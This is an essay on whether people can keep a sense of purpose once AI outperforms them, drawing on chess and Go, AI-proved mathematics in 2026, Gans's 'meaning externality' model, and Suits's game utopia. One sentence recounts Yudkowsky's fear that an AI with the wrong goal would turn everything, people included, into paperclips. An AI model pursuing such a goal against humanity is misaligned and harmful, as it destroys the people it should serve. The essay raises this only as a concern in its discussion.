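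*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written for them, and that those who felt more ownership were more likely to start acting on their goals.

### Could an AI's deeds be ours?

The people who told Collins that "we" had reached the Moon were talking about other human beings. They might not say that "we" had found a cure if an AI found it by itself. If the AI is a tool, its results belong to whoever used it, just as a farmer gets the credit for a field ploughed with a tractor. But the more an AI works out for itself, the less anyone has used it as a tool. Perhaps nobody would get the credit. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an earlier study in which an AI wrote whole postcards for people, who felt little ownership of the messages but did not name the AI as the author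 either.

Parents are proud of what their children do, including things they could never have done themselves. Adoptive parents are proud in the same way, so the pride doesn't depend on shared genes. If people could think of AI as humanity's child, they might take a parent's pride in its discoveries.

The analogy with parents fits a few people much better than the rest of us. Parents are proud partly because they spent years bringing up a particular child. The researchers who trained an AI might feel something similar, but most people are more like the child's neighbours. Neighbours can be proud too, as towns are of their Olympic champions, but this is the same kind of pride that football fans feel.

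Parents also have to face what their children do wrong. Anyone who counts an AI's cures as ours should be prepared to count its crimes as ours too. People would probably prefer not to, given that the students were more willing to say "we" about a win than about a defeat. Even a devoted parent usually wants a life of her own. A mother may be delighted that her daughter plays the violin better than she ever did and still want to play it herself.

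### Making our successors

A bolder view is that humanity exists to make such a child. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. In 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be one. The writer Ginevra Davis discusses both remarks in Arena's *The Silicon Man* (2026) and argues that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life, and that people need not be sad about it.

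Davis thinks people want a meaning of life to be cosmic in scale, to matter to them personally and to be good. She thinks superintelligence is large enough because it might spread through the universe, and personal because AI learns from human writing, including stray forum posts, and would carry a small trace of nearly everyone who has ever posted anything. She admits that her claim that it would be good is the weakest of the three. She calls creating it an act of trust and hope, and points out that people often prepare the way for others, as the immigrants who came through Ellis Island did.

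Her argument that this is our purpose rests on a comparison with biology. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, she says, because the need to crack nuts is why such beaks exist. But such beaks exist because earlier birds used them to crack nuts and survived. No earlier humans built superintelligence, so that can't be why humans exist. People may cause superintelligence without that being their purpose, just as a spark can cause a forest fire without that being its purpose.

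Even a real purpose might not give people's lives meaning. Davis herself cites Nozick's example of people who learn that aliens bred them for food. They would know their purpose, but it would not comfort them. She thinks superintelligence is a better purpose because it could be good, so her view depends heavily on whether it would be good.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once held a similar view. At 17 he called building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life". He later came to fear that an AI with the wrong goal, such as making paperclips, would turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Davis replies that if anything really matters, a greater mind should be able to discover it, and that if nothing does, people lose nothing by being replaced. But a mind might know what matters and not care. Some things may also matter only because people care about them, and those would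 be lost if people were replaced.

Even if superintelligence turns out well and people live happily alongside it, the bootloader view would give a great purpose only to the people who built it. It would give none to anyone born afterwards, because a bootloader is idle once the main program is running. Most people alive today would not have had much of a part either. Someone who posted film reviews in 2009 may have helped to train an AI without knowing it, but he only supplied raw material. The immigrants at Ellis Island at least knew what they had come for, and many of them had children who still needed them.

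### A dividend from AI

Governments could make everybody a part-owner of AI. Alaska does something similar with oil. Since 1982 it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund set up with oil revenue, usually between about $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. A much larger dividend from AI firms could replace people's wages, and it might be easier on their pride than welfare, because owners have a right to their dividends.

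A dividend from AI would deal with the loss of income, but it would not make people useful. It would give them no more of a part in AI's discoveries than Alaska's oil dividend gives residents in drilling. Cash alone did much less for the Rohingya refugees than paid work did, but that cash was closer to aid than to income from something they owned, and people might feel differently about a dividend.

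A dividend could also help people become patrons. Ten thousand people could pool their money to commission a telescope like Lick's, and each would have given up something else for it. If the shares carried votes, people might also gain some control over the AI firms, though shareholder votes can't settle the larger questions about political control of AI. Paying for the telescope and following its discoveries may be enough for someone who simply wants humanity to explore the universe. Many others never had or wanted a part in such projects and may be content with the money.

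Ownership probably would not satisfy a particle physicist. She could own shares in the company whose AI had taken over her subject, and even pay for the AI to work on her favourite question first, but she had wanted to help find the answer.

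## Does an activity lose its point once machines do it better?

An AI may find the answer the particle physicist is looking for before she does. Chess players have been in roughly her position since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and they still play. Whether that should encourage her depends on how similar physics is to chess.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

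More people play chess now than ever before, according to the scientists Chris Kempes and David Krakauer in Nautilus. Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and they say in-person tournaments have grown too. No human will ever match the best programs. AlphaZero reached that level in 2017 after teaching itself for nine hours. But grandmasters use the programs as coaches and still choose their own moves in tournaments.

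We can't tell from the membership figure how chess programs affected participation. Chess.com opened in 2007, ten years after Kasparov lost, so it has no total from before the match to compare, and it counts accounts rather than people who play regularly. The internet also made it much easier to find an opponent, and many people took up chess during the pandemic, around the time of the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Perhaps chess would have grown even faster if no machine had beaten Kasparov. Still, people did not give up the game after a machine beat the best human player.

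Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016 and retired from professional play in 2019. The philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes two of his explanations in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. Lee said that losing to AI "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing", and that even if he became the number one, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". He has also said that he learned Go as an art that two players make together, and that AI took much of this away.

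Go professionals who kept playing made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a Go program to generate 58 billion hypothetical game patterns and judge how each move affected the chance of winning compared with the alternatives. After the programs appeared, players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were more closely associated with good play than in the past.

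This is good news for the quality of Go, but it doesn't answer Lee. A program scored the play, so a player who had memorised the moves a program rates highest would score well. A move new to the records may also be one the player learned from a computer at home. Even if the players worked out the new moves themselves, the study measured how well they played and not whether they still saw the same point in it, so Lee could have played better than ever while enjoying it less.

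Some chess players have a similar complaint. Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, says that the world championship has become less interesting because computers have reduced it largely to technical preparation. He thinks this is why people are taking up Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings help little. If he is right, players have responded to computers by changing the rules to protect the part of the game they liked.

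### Contests and results

Lederman says he knows of nobody who quit the high jump after the invention of mechanical flight. Kempes and Krakauer make the same point about the marathon. Sebastian Sawe ran the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds, and they estimate a Bugatti could cover the distance in about twelve minutes. Nobody thinks less of Sawe, because "the marathon was never a means of transport".

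In a contest, the point is that people play. A car can get a runner to the finish, but she wanted to run there. In an inquiry or a search for a cure, the point is the result. A child with malaria gets everything he needs from a drug that a machine discovered, and it would be very strange for his parents to hold out for one that a person had found. So machines can beat people at a contest and leave its point intact, but once they supply the results of an inquiry, people's efforts to get those results have lost theirs. (The philosopher Bernard Suits went so far as to define a game by its unnecessary obstacles. A disease is a necessary one.)

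The history of calculation fits this distinction. Lederman recalls William Shanks, who in 1873 worked out π by hand to 707 digits, but made a mistake at the 527th that made all the later digits unreliable. Shanks later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s a machine could make the table in a day. People wanted the table for its numbers, so they no longer had a reason to calculate it by hand. People now also compete at reciting π from memory, and machines haven't spoiled those competitions.

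Polak makes nearly the same objection to Lederman's example of high jumpers. He says we watch the high jump to see a human being jump, but with intellectual work other people want the product. Lederman replies that this is "kind of the point", because we might come to value the activity as we now value the product. That could happen with some kinds of work. People might enjoy watching two doctors race to diagnose an actor with invented symptoms. But people with real symptoms would still want the correct diagnosis, and rightly so, however much they admired the doctors.

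The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks people keep up an activity after machines overtake them if it has a social, physical and amateur tradition, but not if all its meaning came from professional prestige or economic necessity. Chess was always a game, even though some people made a job of it, whereas back-office accounting was not. He adds that AI can weaken people's sense of purpose without being better than them, as long as it is good enough and cheaper. His comments appear in *İnsanlık yapay zekâ sonrası yeni anlam kaynakları bulabilecek mi?*, a Turkish newspaper article on whether people will find new sources of meaning after AI.

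Frey is probably right about accounting, but his test gives no clear answer for the sciences, which have both amateurs and professionals. An amateur astronomer may love cold nights at the telescope and also want to be the first to find a comet. If a machine finds every comet first, he can still enjoy the nights but can no longer make the discovery.

Asking what a person wants from an activity is therefore better than sorting whole fields into contests and inquiries. It also helps explain why Lee retired. Go is a contest, and he could still have tried to beat every other human, as Sawe tries to beat every other runner. But he seems to have wanted to be the strongest player there was, and perhaps also to help find out how good Go could be. Once AI played better than any human, he could no longer be the strongest player, and he had much less chance of helping to find out how good Go could be.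 Another player who wants something else from Go could still have good reasons to carry on.

Exploration can mix the two. In Lederman's telling, Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott, who got there a month later, was devastated to have come "without the reward of priority". They were racing each other, but the winner also got something that nobody could win again. A machine getting there first might not have spoiled this, since robots reached Mars decades ago and people still want to be the first human there. Alex Fischer, a physicist who explores caves as a hobby, wrote in reply to Lederman that deep caves are the last places where people can chart something wholly unknown. He said that if AI made him obsolete in physics, he might make caving his life's purpose, at least until robots got good at it. He evidently wants to map the cave, not just climb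 down it, so he would lose more to a robot than Amundsen would have.

### Does it matter who finds it first?

Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life. He worries that they are scarce, since nobody can be the first to discover something already known. If AI makes all the remaining discoveries, no human will be able to live a life devoted to discovery. He nevertheless concludes that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because it was still his discovery that saved all those people.

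I think this is right about priority, but it doesn't address the more worrying loss, which is that other people would no longer depend on our work. The alien in the story kept its penicillin to itself, so Fleming's patients still needed him. An AI would be more like an alien that had landed in London in 1920 and handed out penicillin to the public. Fleming could still have rediscovered it in his laboratory with the same skill and joy, but his discovery would not have saved anyone.

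Lederman discusses this loss under the heading of service, by which he means work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks service is good in itself and that its disappearance would be a real loss, but he denies that it would make the world worse overall. He asks what "stranger narcissism" there could be than bemoaning the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to keep diseases going, but less fair to a researcher who is delighted that the disease has gone and sorry that she had no part in ending it.

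Lederman compares Lee's loss to that of the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. One village's word for chestnut porridge is *skelt* and another's is *pult*, and on the walk up to one village's summer pastures, every hundred yards has its own name. The young no longer speak the dialect, and they drive up too fast to name the places. He thinks it reasonable to grieve for this, but even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects people could grieve for needed work in the same way while agreeing that the world was better without it. On this view, Lee and Lederman himself are "out of date models", and their grandchildren will value other things. Like Amodei, he gives no evidence for this. He doesn't expect his arguments to console him, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not merely acquire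 it.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had to face this question sooner than most scientists. In July 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find something that had eluded mathematicians since 1939, Fortune reported, under a headline that included the phrase "very rapid and very unsettling change". On 8 September OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

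It will take time to find out how much of this is correct. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every logical step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that even with a Lean proof, someone has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one the mathematicians had in mind. He cites an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found discrepancies between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes argument and its Lean version, and who argue that checking the Lean version does not establish the written argument.

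Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician best known for his work on the equations of general relativity, accepts that many of the results are correct, but some are less impressive than they sound. The Navier–Stokes solution adds a specially designed outside force to the fluid, which the rules of the prize allow. He expects the solution to be unstable and of little use for understanding real fluids. The manuscripts also include work related to other Clay problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but The Next Web describes a narrower result about the function in that hypothesis, not a proof of it.

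Mathematicians disagree about what this means for them. Hugo Duminil-Copin said that the October release had "annihilated" his field of research. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman is hopeful about mathematics, and he calls Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible because it demoralises the young. He is also angry with OpenAI for publishing results faster than anybody can check them, and for explaining too little about the ideas in them and how they build on earlier work.

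Klainerman's hope rests on the claim that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Klainerman says mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman and his colleagues have a complete proof of the stability of black holes, but it is well over two thousand pages long. He can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows why it works. If AI took over theorem-proving altogether, people would still have to decide which questions matter and develop the concepts that make the answers illuminating.

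Klainerman's defence is partly an account of what mathematics is for, which is persuasive, and partly a prediction that AI won't be able to invent concepts, which Tsimerman denies. Klainerman's reason is that AI systems learn from finished texts, which leave out the imagination that produced them. He also asks what goal anyone could set a machine that would lead it to discover calculus. But natural selection favoured animals that survived and bred, and that was enough to produce a species that discovered calculus. Klainerman might not accept the comparison, since he doubts that the brain fully explains the mind. If AI does learn to invent concepts, it could do Galois's kind of work and not only Abel's, and Klainerman's defence would then apply only to what people get from understanding the ideas.

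This also weakens Klainerman's reply to his colleague Gregory Conti. Conti's *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, published in Compact, opens with American Secretary of State Marco Rubio's remark that communism doesn't even sound good in theory. One could make the same objection to a future in which AI does everything, since it might not be a good life even if it worked perfectly. Klainerman reports that Conti fears people will lose the achievements through which they develop their abilities and find a vocation, and so lose their reasons to strive. He answers that Conti wrongly assumes machines will exhaust what is worth doing, when every solved problem raises new questions. That is true, but Conti's concern still holds if AI gets to the new questions first too.

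Klainerman's second answer doesn't depend on AI's limits. He says capable robots could give ordinary people the help that only aristocrats once had, and more time for friends, learning and public service. He adds that neither leisure nor economic necessity guarantees a meaningful life. Conti could agree and still say that a talented student needs something to become good at.

### Understanding a proof that a machine found

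Suppose that an AI proves a theorem and a mathematician then spends a year working out why it is true. She wants to understand it herself, and no one can do that for her, just as no one can learn a language for her. She isn't in a contest, since she has no opponent and doesn't care how long anyone else would take. She isn't doing an ordinary inquiry either, because the answer was known before she started.

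So the simple distinction between contests and results needs an addition. Some results are useful wherever they come from, like the drug for malaria. Others exist only in the person who reaches them, and AI can help her get there but can't arrive in her place. (Bostrom's brain-editing machines would be an exception.)

Several people hope that science can keep its point as a way for humans to understand what machines have already discovered. Lederman reads the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh as suggesting that mathematics may come to be about human understanding rather than getting the answers. Lederman agrees that some truths are good for us to understand even if something else discovered them first. Kempes and Krakauer imagine aliens who land on Earth already knowing everything we hope to discover. Scientists would still have plenty to do, they say, because learning what the aliens knew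 might take generations. They also point out that early Western scientists thought they were uncovering the mind of God and weren't discouraged that God already knew the answers.

Those scientists, however, could not learn how the planets moved by asking God. They had to work it out themselves, or nobody on Earth would have known. The mathematician can ask the AI to explain its proof, and to explain it again more slowly. She still has to understand it herself, but she is now a student, and nobody else's knowledge depends on whether she succeeds.

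She might hope to become useful again by explaining the proof. There is a lot of that work now. Klainerman looks forward to finding the essential ideas in AI's proofs and developing them into broader theories, which he says is the part of mathematics he most enjoys. But explaining is a service to other people, and AGI would explain at least as well as he does. A reader who only wants to grasp the theorem would go to whichever teacher was clearer. Mathematicians would therefore still have a reason to understand proofs for themselves, but finding proofs and teaching them to others would lose much of their point.

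Klainerman worries about doctoral students in mathematics, who learn research by understanding and extending other people's work. They can now have AI do much of this and get results without becoming independent mathematicians. The understanding would still be worth having, but fewer people might work for it if they no longer needed it to get results.

Some of AI's work may also be beyond our understanding. Lederman feels that he has a small part in humanity's grand projects today, although he calls his own field a little backwater. He can't follow all the details of what the best researchers do, but he understands enough to feel part of the joint effort. He fears that AI's work would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. If so, he would lose more than his part in the work, since it is hard to identify with a project that you can't follow at all. Kempes and Krakauer are more cheerful.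 They quote the writer Ted Chiang's idea that we may spend our time interpreting what AI has done, as scholars interpret difficult texts. Their hope depends on AI producing ideas that people can understand only by working hard, because interpreters will fail if the results are wholly incomprehensible and will have much less to do if AI explains them well.

Kempes and Krakauer's other example is the mechanical watch. In 1969 Seiko introduced a quartz watch that was far more accurate than any mechanical one, and the Swiss industry nearly collapsed. It recovered by making ever more intricate watches. Many now contain a tourbillon, a device from 1795 that compensates for the effect of gravity on pocket watches. In a wristwatch it only shows off the watchmaker's skill. Kempes and Krakauer take this as evidence that people come to care about craft and meaning once an activity no longer has to be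 useful. It may be, but anyone who wants the time can use quartz, and the makers of tourbillons depend on a few rich customers. If science survived in the same way, it would still have a point, but for far fewer scientists.

*When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same possibility for art. Human artists might end up like artisans, whose handmade goods appeal to a small group with expensive tastes. The post describes a test by the novelist Vauhini Vara, who had an AI imitate passages from her unpublished novel. She sent two of the imitations and two of her own passages to seven readers who knew her work well. None identified more than half correctly, and a novelist who had shared work with her since college got all four wrong. In another test, creative writing students preferred AI's imitations of known authors nearly two-thirds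 of the time.

Four short passages and seven of Vara's friends are too little evidence to show whether AI could do this for a whole novel. But suppose it always could. A reader who just wants a good story would have no reason to look for a human author. A reader who wants to know what Vara makes of the world would still want to read her, even if he couldn't tell her writing from the AI's, just as he would want a letter from a friend to be written by the friend. So art would keep its point for some readers and lose it for others. Writing would also lose its point for authors who can't make a living without the readers who just want a good story.

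### When a demonstration is enough

Work can also lose some of its point while a person is still doing it. The working paper *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models jobs in which people value both producing something useful and knowing that it depends on their own contribution. A machine that could credibly do the job can weaken the second source of value even if the employer never replaces anyone.

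The following example illustrates the mechanism with simplified symbols and numbers that are not Gans's own. Suppose that Ana reads X-rays at a clinic.

- *V* is what a day of her readings is worth: $300.
- *F*, for fallback, is what she thinks the clinic would have got that day without her. At first a busy colleague would have managed $100 worth.
- *a* and *b* are how much pay she would give up for each dollar of useful output, and for each dollar that depends on her: 0.1 and 0.2.
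- *U* is what a day in her next best job would be worth to her: $250.

The meaning that Ana gets from a day's work, in money, is

*M* = *aV* + *b*(*V* − *F*) = 30 + 40 = $70.

She will stay as long as her wage and the meaning are together worth at least *U*, so the lowest wage that will keep her is *U* − *M*, or $180. That leaves the clinic $120 a day.

Now a company demonstrates a machine that could do $250 worth of readings. Ana's *F* rises from $100 to $250, and her *M* falls to 30 + 10 = $40. She still reads the same X-rays just as well, but the clinic has to pay her $210 to keep her, which leaves it with $90. If she can't easily leave and her wage rises by only $10, she bears the other $20 of the loss. Gans likewise finds that pay rises when wages adjust fully, and that workers bear some of the loss when wages adjust only in part.

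The loss can also create a market for the machine. Suppose the machine costs $145 a day to run, which would leave the clinic $105. Before the demonstration, the clinic wouldn't have taken it even for free, because employing Ana left it $120. Employing her now leaves it $90, so it would pay up to $15 a day for a licence. If it pays the full $15, the clinic and the developer together have $105, less than the $120 the clinic used to have alone. Ana is no better off, since she moves to a job worth the same $250 to her. The developer therefore makes money even though the three of them are worse off in total. Gans calls the harm a "meaning externality", an externality being a harm that somebody causes others without paying for it.

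Advertising alone can cause this harm. If the company convinces Ana that the machine is as good as she is, her *F* rises to $300 and her *M* falls to $30. The clinic then has to pay her $220, and the developer can charge up to $25. The machine has not improved, so the extra $10 comes entirely from her lower opinion of her own contribution. Gans likewise distinguishes making a machine better, which improves output, from merely making it better known.

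One might reply that the company has done nothing wrong if it told Ana the truth. SmarterArticles reports that Gans counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a belief that a truthful demonstration might correct. That seems generous for a worker who had always been dispensable and didn't know it. But the clinic really did depend on Ana until somebody built the machine, and she learned from an honest demonstration that this had changed.

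The model shows what would follow if workers care about being needed, but it doesn't measure how many do. The third of workers in Jacobs's survey who put purpose, learning or contribution first might include many people like Ana, but he didn't ask them about fallbacks. SmarterArticles cites a study of twenty European countries by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, in which robots in industry increased by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020. That increase was associated with a 3.5% fall in how meaningful workers found their jobs. The fall is small, and robots that firms have installed can change a job in many ways besides making the worker feel less needed.

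Ana's sums also suggest why chess players were safe. If Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent years, stayed at home, putting a computer at his board wouldn't make up for his absence, because people had come to see him play. His *F* stays near zero however good the programs get. So does the *F* of the mathematician who wants to understand a theorem, because an AI can't understand it for her. But for the physicist who wants humanity to know the answer, *F* could rise to *V*, and she would then lose the part of her work's meaning that came from being needed.

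## Could chosen challenges and games supply purpose?

A chess program can't replace Magnus Carlsen, because people come to see him play. If enough of what people care about were like this, they would have purposes after AGI that no machine could take over. The philosopher Bernard Suits went further in *The Grasshopper* (1978), arguing that people in a perfect world would have nothing to do but play games, and that this would be the best life possible.

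### What a game is

"Playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", Suits wrote, in a line that The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes along with his longer definition. The longer one has four parts, which golf illustrates well:

- The goal is something one could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball's being in a hole. Suits called it "prelusory", from *ludus*, the Latin for play.
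- The means are whatever the rules allow, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The rules forbid better means in favour of worse ones. A golfer may not pick up the ball and carry it to the hole.
- The "lusory attitude" is the player's acceptance of these rules just because they make the game possible.

A robot could drop a ball into all eighteen holes in a few minutes, but the golfer would not have played a round. Winning, unlike putting a ball in a hole, makes sense only within the rules. Suits observed that a card player who cheats to get the pot has stopped trying to win the game and is now trying to get money. Asking an AI for help would be cheating in the same way.

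Chosen games partly meet Bostrom's demand that a purpose be something a person has to work at. Nobody has to play golf, but a woman who wants to finish a round in under ninety strokes has to hit the ball herself, even if a machine could do it for her.

### The Grasshopper's utopia

In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper idles all summer and starves in winter, while the ants work and survive. Suits turns the Grasshopper into a philosopher who would rather die than work. The Grasshopper says prudent people give up something good only when they must to get something better, and try to make such sacrifices as rare as possible. If they succeeded completely, nobody would need to be prudent. He thinks the only argument against his way of life is that people currently die if they do not work, which AGI could change.

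According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the blog of the philosopher John Danaher, Suits then imagines a world where machines read people's minds, so that anyone who wants a house only has to think of one. Suits supposes that people there also have no unmet emotional needs and already know everything worth knowing. One inhabitant, John Striver, gets bored and takes up carpentry. Another, William Seeker, works on scientific problems without looking up the answers. Striver could have had a house by wishing for it, so his carpentry is a voluntary attempt to overcome an unnecessary obstacle, which makes it a game.

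This argument by elimination does not rule out every alternative to games. People could still sit in the sun, listen to music and enjoy a friend's company, none of which is a game. The argument also shows at most what people would do in such a world, and gives no reason to think they would find it enough.

In *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (2019), Christopher Yorke raises a different objection. He argues that a culture in which nobody needs to do anything for the sake of anything else is so foreign to us that we can't imagine the games people would play there, so we have no good reason to believe that those games are the ideal of existence. Yorke keeps the idea as a standard to aim at when designing games today. His objection has less force against a world where AI has only taken over the work, because people there would be much like us and could play the games we know.

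Suits had his own doubts. The Grasshopper dreams that everyone alive is playing a game without knowing it, and that people vanish as soon as he convinces them of it. At the end of the book he has another vision, in which some of the people in utopia decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those the machines supply, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the machines and forget that they were ever playing.

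Research Outreach (2020) describes this as a choice between oblivion and mass delusion, which Suits never resolved. It reports a tentative solution from the philosopher Deborah Vossen, who proposes that the goal of life is the absorbed state of being "in the zone", and that utopians should devise magnificent games to bring it about. But Peer, the blissful woodworker in Egan's novel, is in the zone all day, and his life still seems to have gone wrong. Absorption would keep people from minding that their work was only a game, even if they had good reason to mind.

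### Danaher's choice of games over cyborgs

Danaher, who wrote with Nyholm about the achievement gap at work, takes up Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks work makes most people miserable and that we should hasten its end. But he also worries that automation will leave people passive, receiving good things without bringing any about, which is close to the spectator problem. So he looks for a future that would keep people active, and considers two possibilities at length.

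In Danaher's cyborg utopia, people merge with machines. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he accepts that this would make new kinds of science and art possible, but rejects it because people would become too dependent on technology and would still have to spend their lives working. Neither reason would persuade the particle physicist. She wants a life of work, and if merging with a machine let her keep up with AI, she might still find her answer. The objection about dependence is also surprising, because people who play games while machines grow their food depend on technology about as heavily as anyone could. Danaher may think it worse to have the technology inside one's head, where somebody else could alter it.

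John Danaher prefers what he calls the virtual utopia, in which people invent and play games and explore virtual worlds. According to Vector's review of his book *Automation and Utopia*, he claims that people would remain agents, could live in many different ways, and would keep a meaningful connection to the real world, and that society would be stable. People who disagree about the good life could each choose a world that suits them without imposing it on anyone else.

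Danaher's virtual utopia differs from Nozick's experience machine, where a man in a tank believes he is writing a novel when he isn't. Someone playing an online strategy game knows that her empire is pretend, and she really does choose her moves, get better at the game and make friends with her allies. By Bradford's standard she can achieve a great deal, but nothing that people outside the game are waiting for. Danaher accepts that loss because he thinks agency and achievement matter more, so his utopia doesn't solve the spectator problem for anyone who wants to affect what happens outside the game.

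### Trivial goals and easy exits

The philosopher Thomas Hurka agrees with Suits that games are good, because doing something difficult is good. This holds even if the goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, doesn't matter outside the game. But Hurka denies that games are the best thing in life, because something equally difficult that also does good is better. A surgeon who saves a patient has done more than one who performs the same operation just as skilfully in a simulator.

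Avery Kolers answers Hurka in *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015) and defends the view that the best life is one a person plays as a game. He has in mind an open role-playing game with smaller games inside it, and he thinks its quality depends partly on there being "no more people than players". A spectator seems to be a person who isn't a player. If so, even someone who thinks of life as a game has reason to worry about AI playing it for us.

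Hurka's comparison seems right, though incomplete. It implies that AGI would take away the better of two goods and leave the other, which is a loss but not a disaster. The remaining good may be enough for many people. Wolf counts basketball among the things worth loving, even though putting a ball through a hoop is trivial outside the game. The skill, teamwork and history of the sport are not obviously trivial.

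A second complaint is that people can quit a chosen challenge whenever they like. People get up for work because they will lose their homes if they don't pay the rent, whereas a golfer who wakes up to rain can stay in bed. If Bostrom is right that necessities give human life its structure, hobbies may not be binding enough to replace them.

One response is to make the danger real. Alexander's *Book Review* picks out a passing suggestion in *Deep Utopia* that there might be zones without any machines to rescue people, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse could die there. Alexander thinks this is the best idea in the book, but he asks what should happen if she lies in the crevasse shouting that she has changed her mind. (Whether an AI ought ever to withhold help is a large question in itself.)

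A gentler response is to involve other people. People often take on obligations by choice, and they usually keep them because someone is counting on them. A goalkeeper who misses a match lets down ten teammates, and they will be annoyed with him even though none of them had to take up football. Parents who chose to have a child still have to feed the baby at night.

Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, the contest would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. If people had robot bodies, the richest might buy the strongest one, and it would be hard to say what counted as an unfair advantage. This is a serious problem for professional sport, which needs suspense, but much less so for the many people who run marathons knowing they have no chance of winning.

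### Purposes that only one person can serve

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom starts with games before looking for firmer sources of purpose. Games supply what he calls artificial purpose, an aim that people adopt to have something to strive for. His example is climbing Everest. A machine could put a climber on the summit, but a helicopter could do that today, and climbers already regard it as cheating. Hammerton notes that AI could also design challenges to suit people's AI-enhanced abilities.

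Bostrom suggests that one person could give a purpose to another who wants to make a difference to somebody. In Alexander's summary, A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest, using technology to induce the sadness if necessary. B now has to climb, because A's happiness depends on it. A agrees to this because giving B a purpose lets A make a difference too.

Alexander rightly finds this a little gimmicky. A has created a problem so that B can solve it, as a government might invent a project to keep James's recruits busy, and the two could agree to drop it whenever they liked. Alexander's more natural example is a sporting contest that a community already cares about, such as the World Cup. The fans' hopes exist before anyone thinks of giving the players a purpose, and a goal scored by a robot would not fulfil them.

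People have many wishes of this kind in everyday life. The Independent mentions two that Bostrom groups under "sociocultural entanglement": caring for someone you love, and making a gift by hand to express your feelings for them. Similarly, a boy who wants his father at the school play wants the father himself to be there, and his attendance is not a means to something that an AI could provide more efficiently. In the terms of Ana's clinic, the fallback is close to zero.

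Tradition works the same way. A robot can't go to church for a Christian at Easter or fast for a Jew on Yom Kippur. Someone without a religion can still honour her ancestors. If her grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, the granddaughter can fulfil that hope, but an AI that kept a perfect record of the grandmother's life would not. These obligations also bind people more strongly than a hobby does, because people did not invent them and can't renegotiate them with the dead.

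Alexander worries that superintelligence might discover which religion, if any, is true. If none is, the rituals lose their point, which is a real difficulty for believers. If one is, going to church could become a routine obligation. This second worry is less convincing, since many people in the past were certain their religion was true and still prayed with feeling.

Bostrom's personal purposes are secure only while people go on wanting things from one another. The boy might come to prefer an AI that never missed a play. If he doesn't, the father has something close to useful work, since the boy would miss him if he stayed away, but he still has no part in humanity's large projects. Only some of the traditions offer that. A pilgrim to Mecca belongs to something as large as any space programme, but the granddaughter's tradition makes her part of only a family.

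### Is loving the good enough?

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to be directed towards what is good in a way that produces something of value. People could not do this if their efforts made no difference. According to Hammerton's review, Bostrom accepts this consequence of Metz's theory but asks why it shouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good around us. Utopia would contain more good than the present world, and people would have more time to appreciate it. On Bostrom's own theory of meaning, a life can be meaningful without producing any good.

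If Bostrom is right, a spectator can have a meaningful life as long as she watches in the right spirit, which is harder than it sounds. A fan who stops watching when her team is losing doesn't love the game in the required way, and a person who takes the cure for malaria without ever wondering at it also falls short. But watching would not satisfy everyone. A man who loves music and has always wanted to play the cello does not get what he wants by becoming a better listener.

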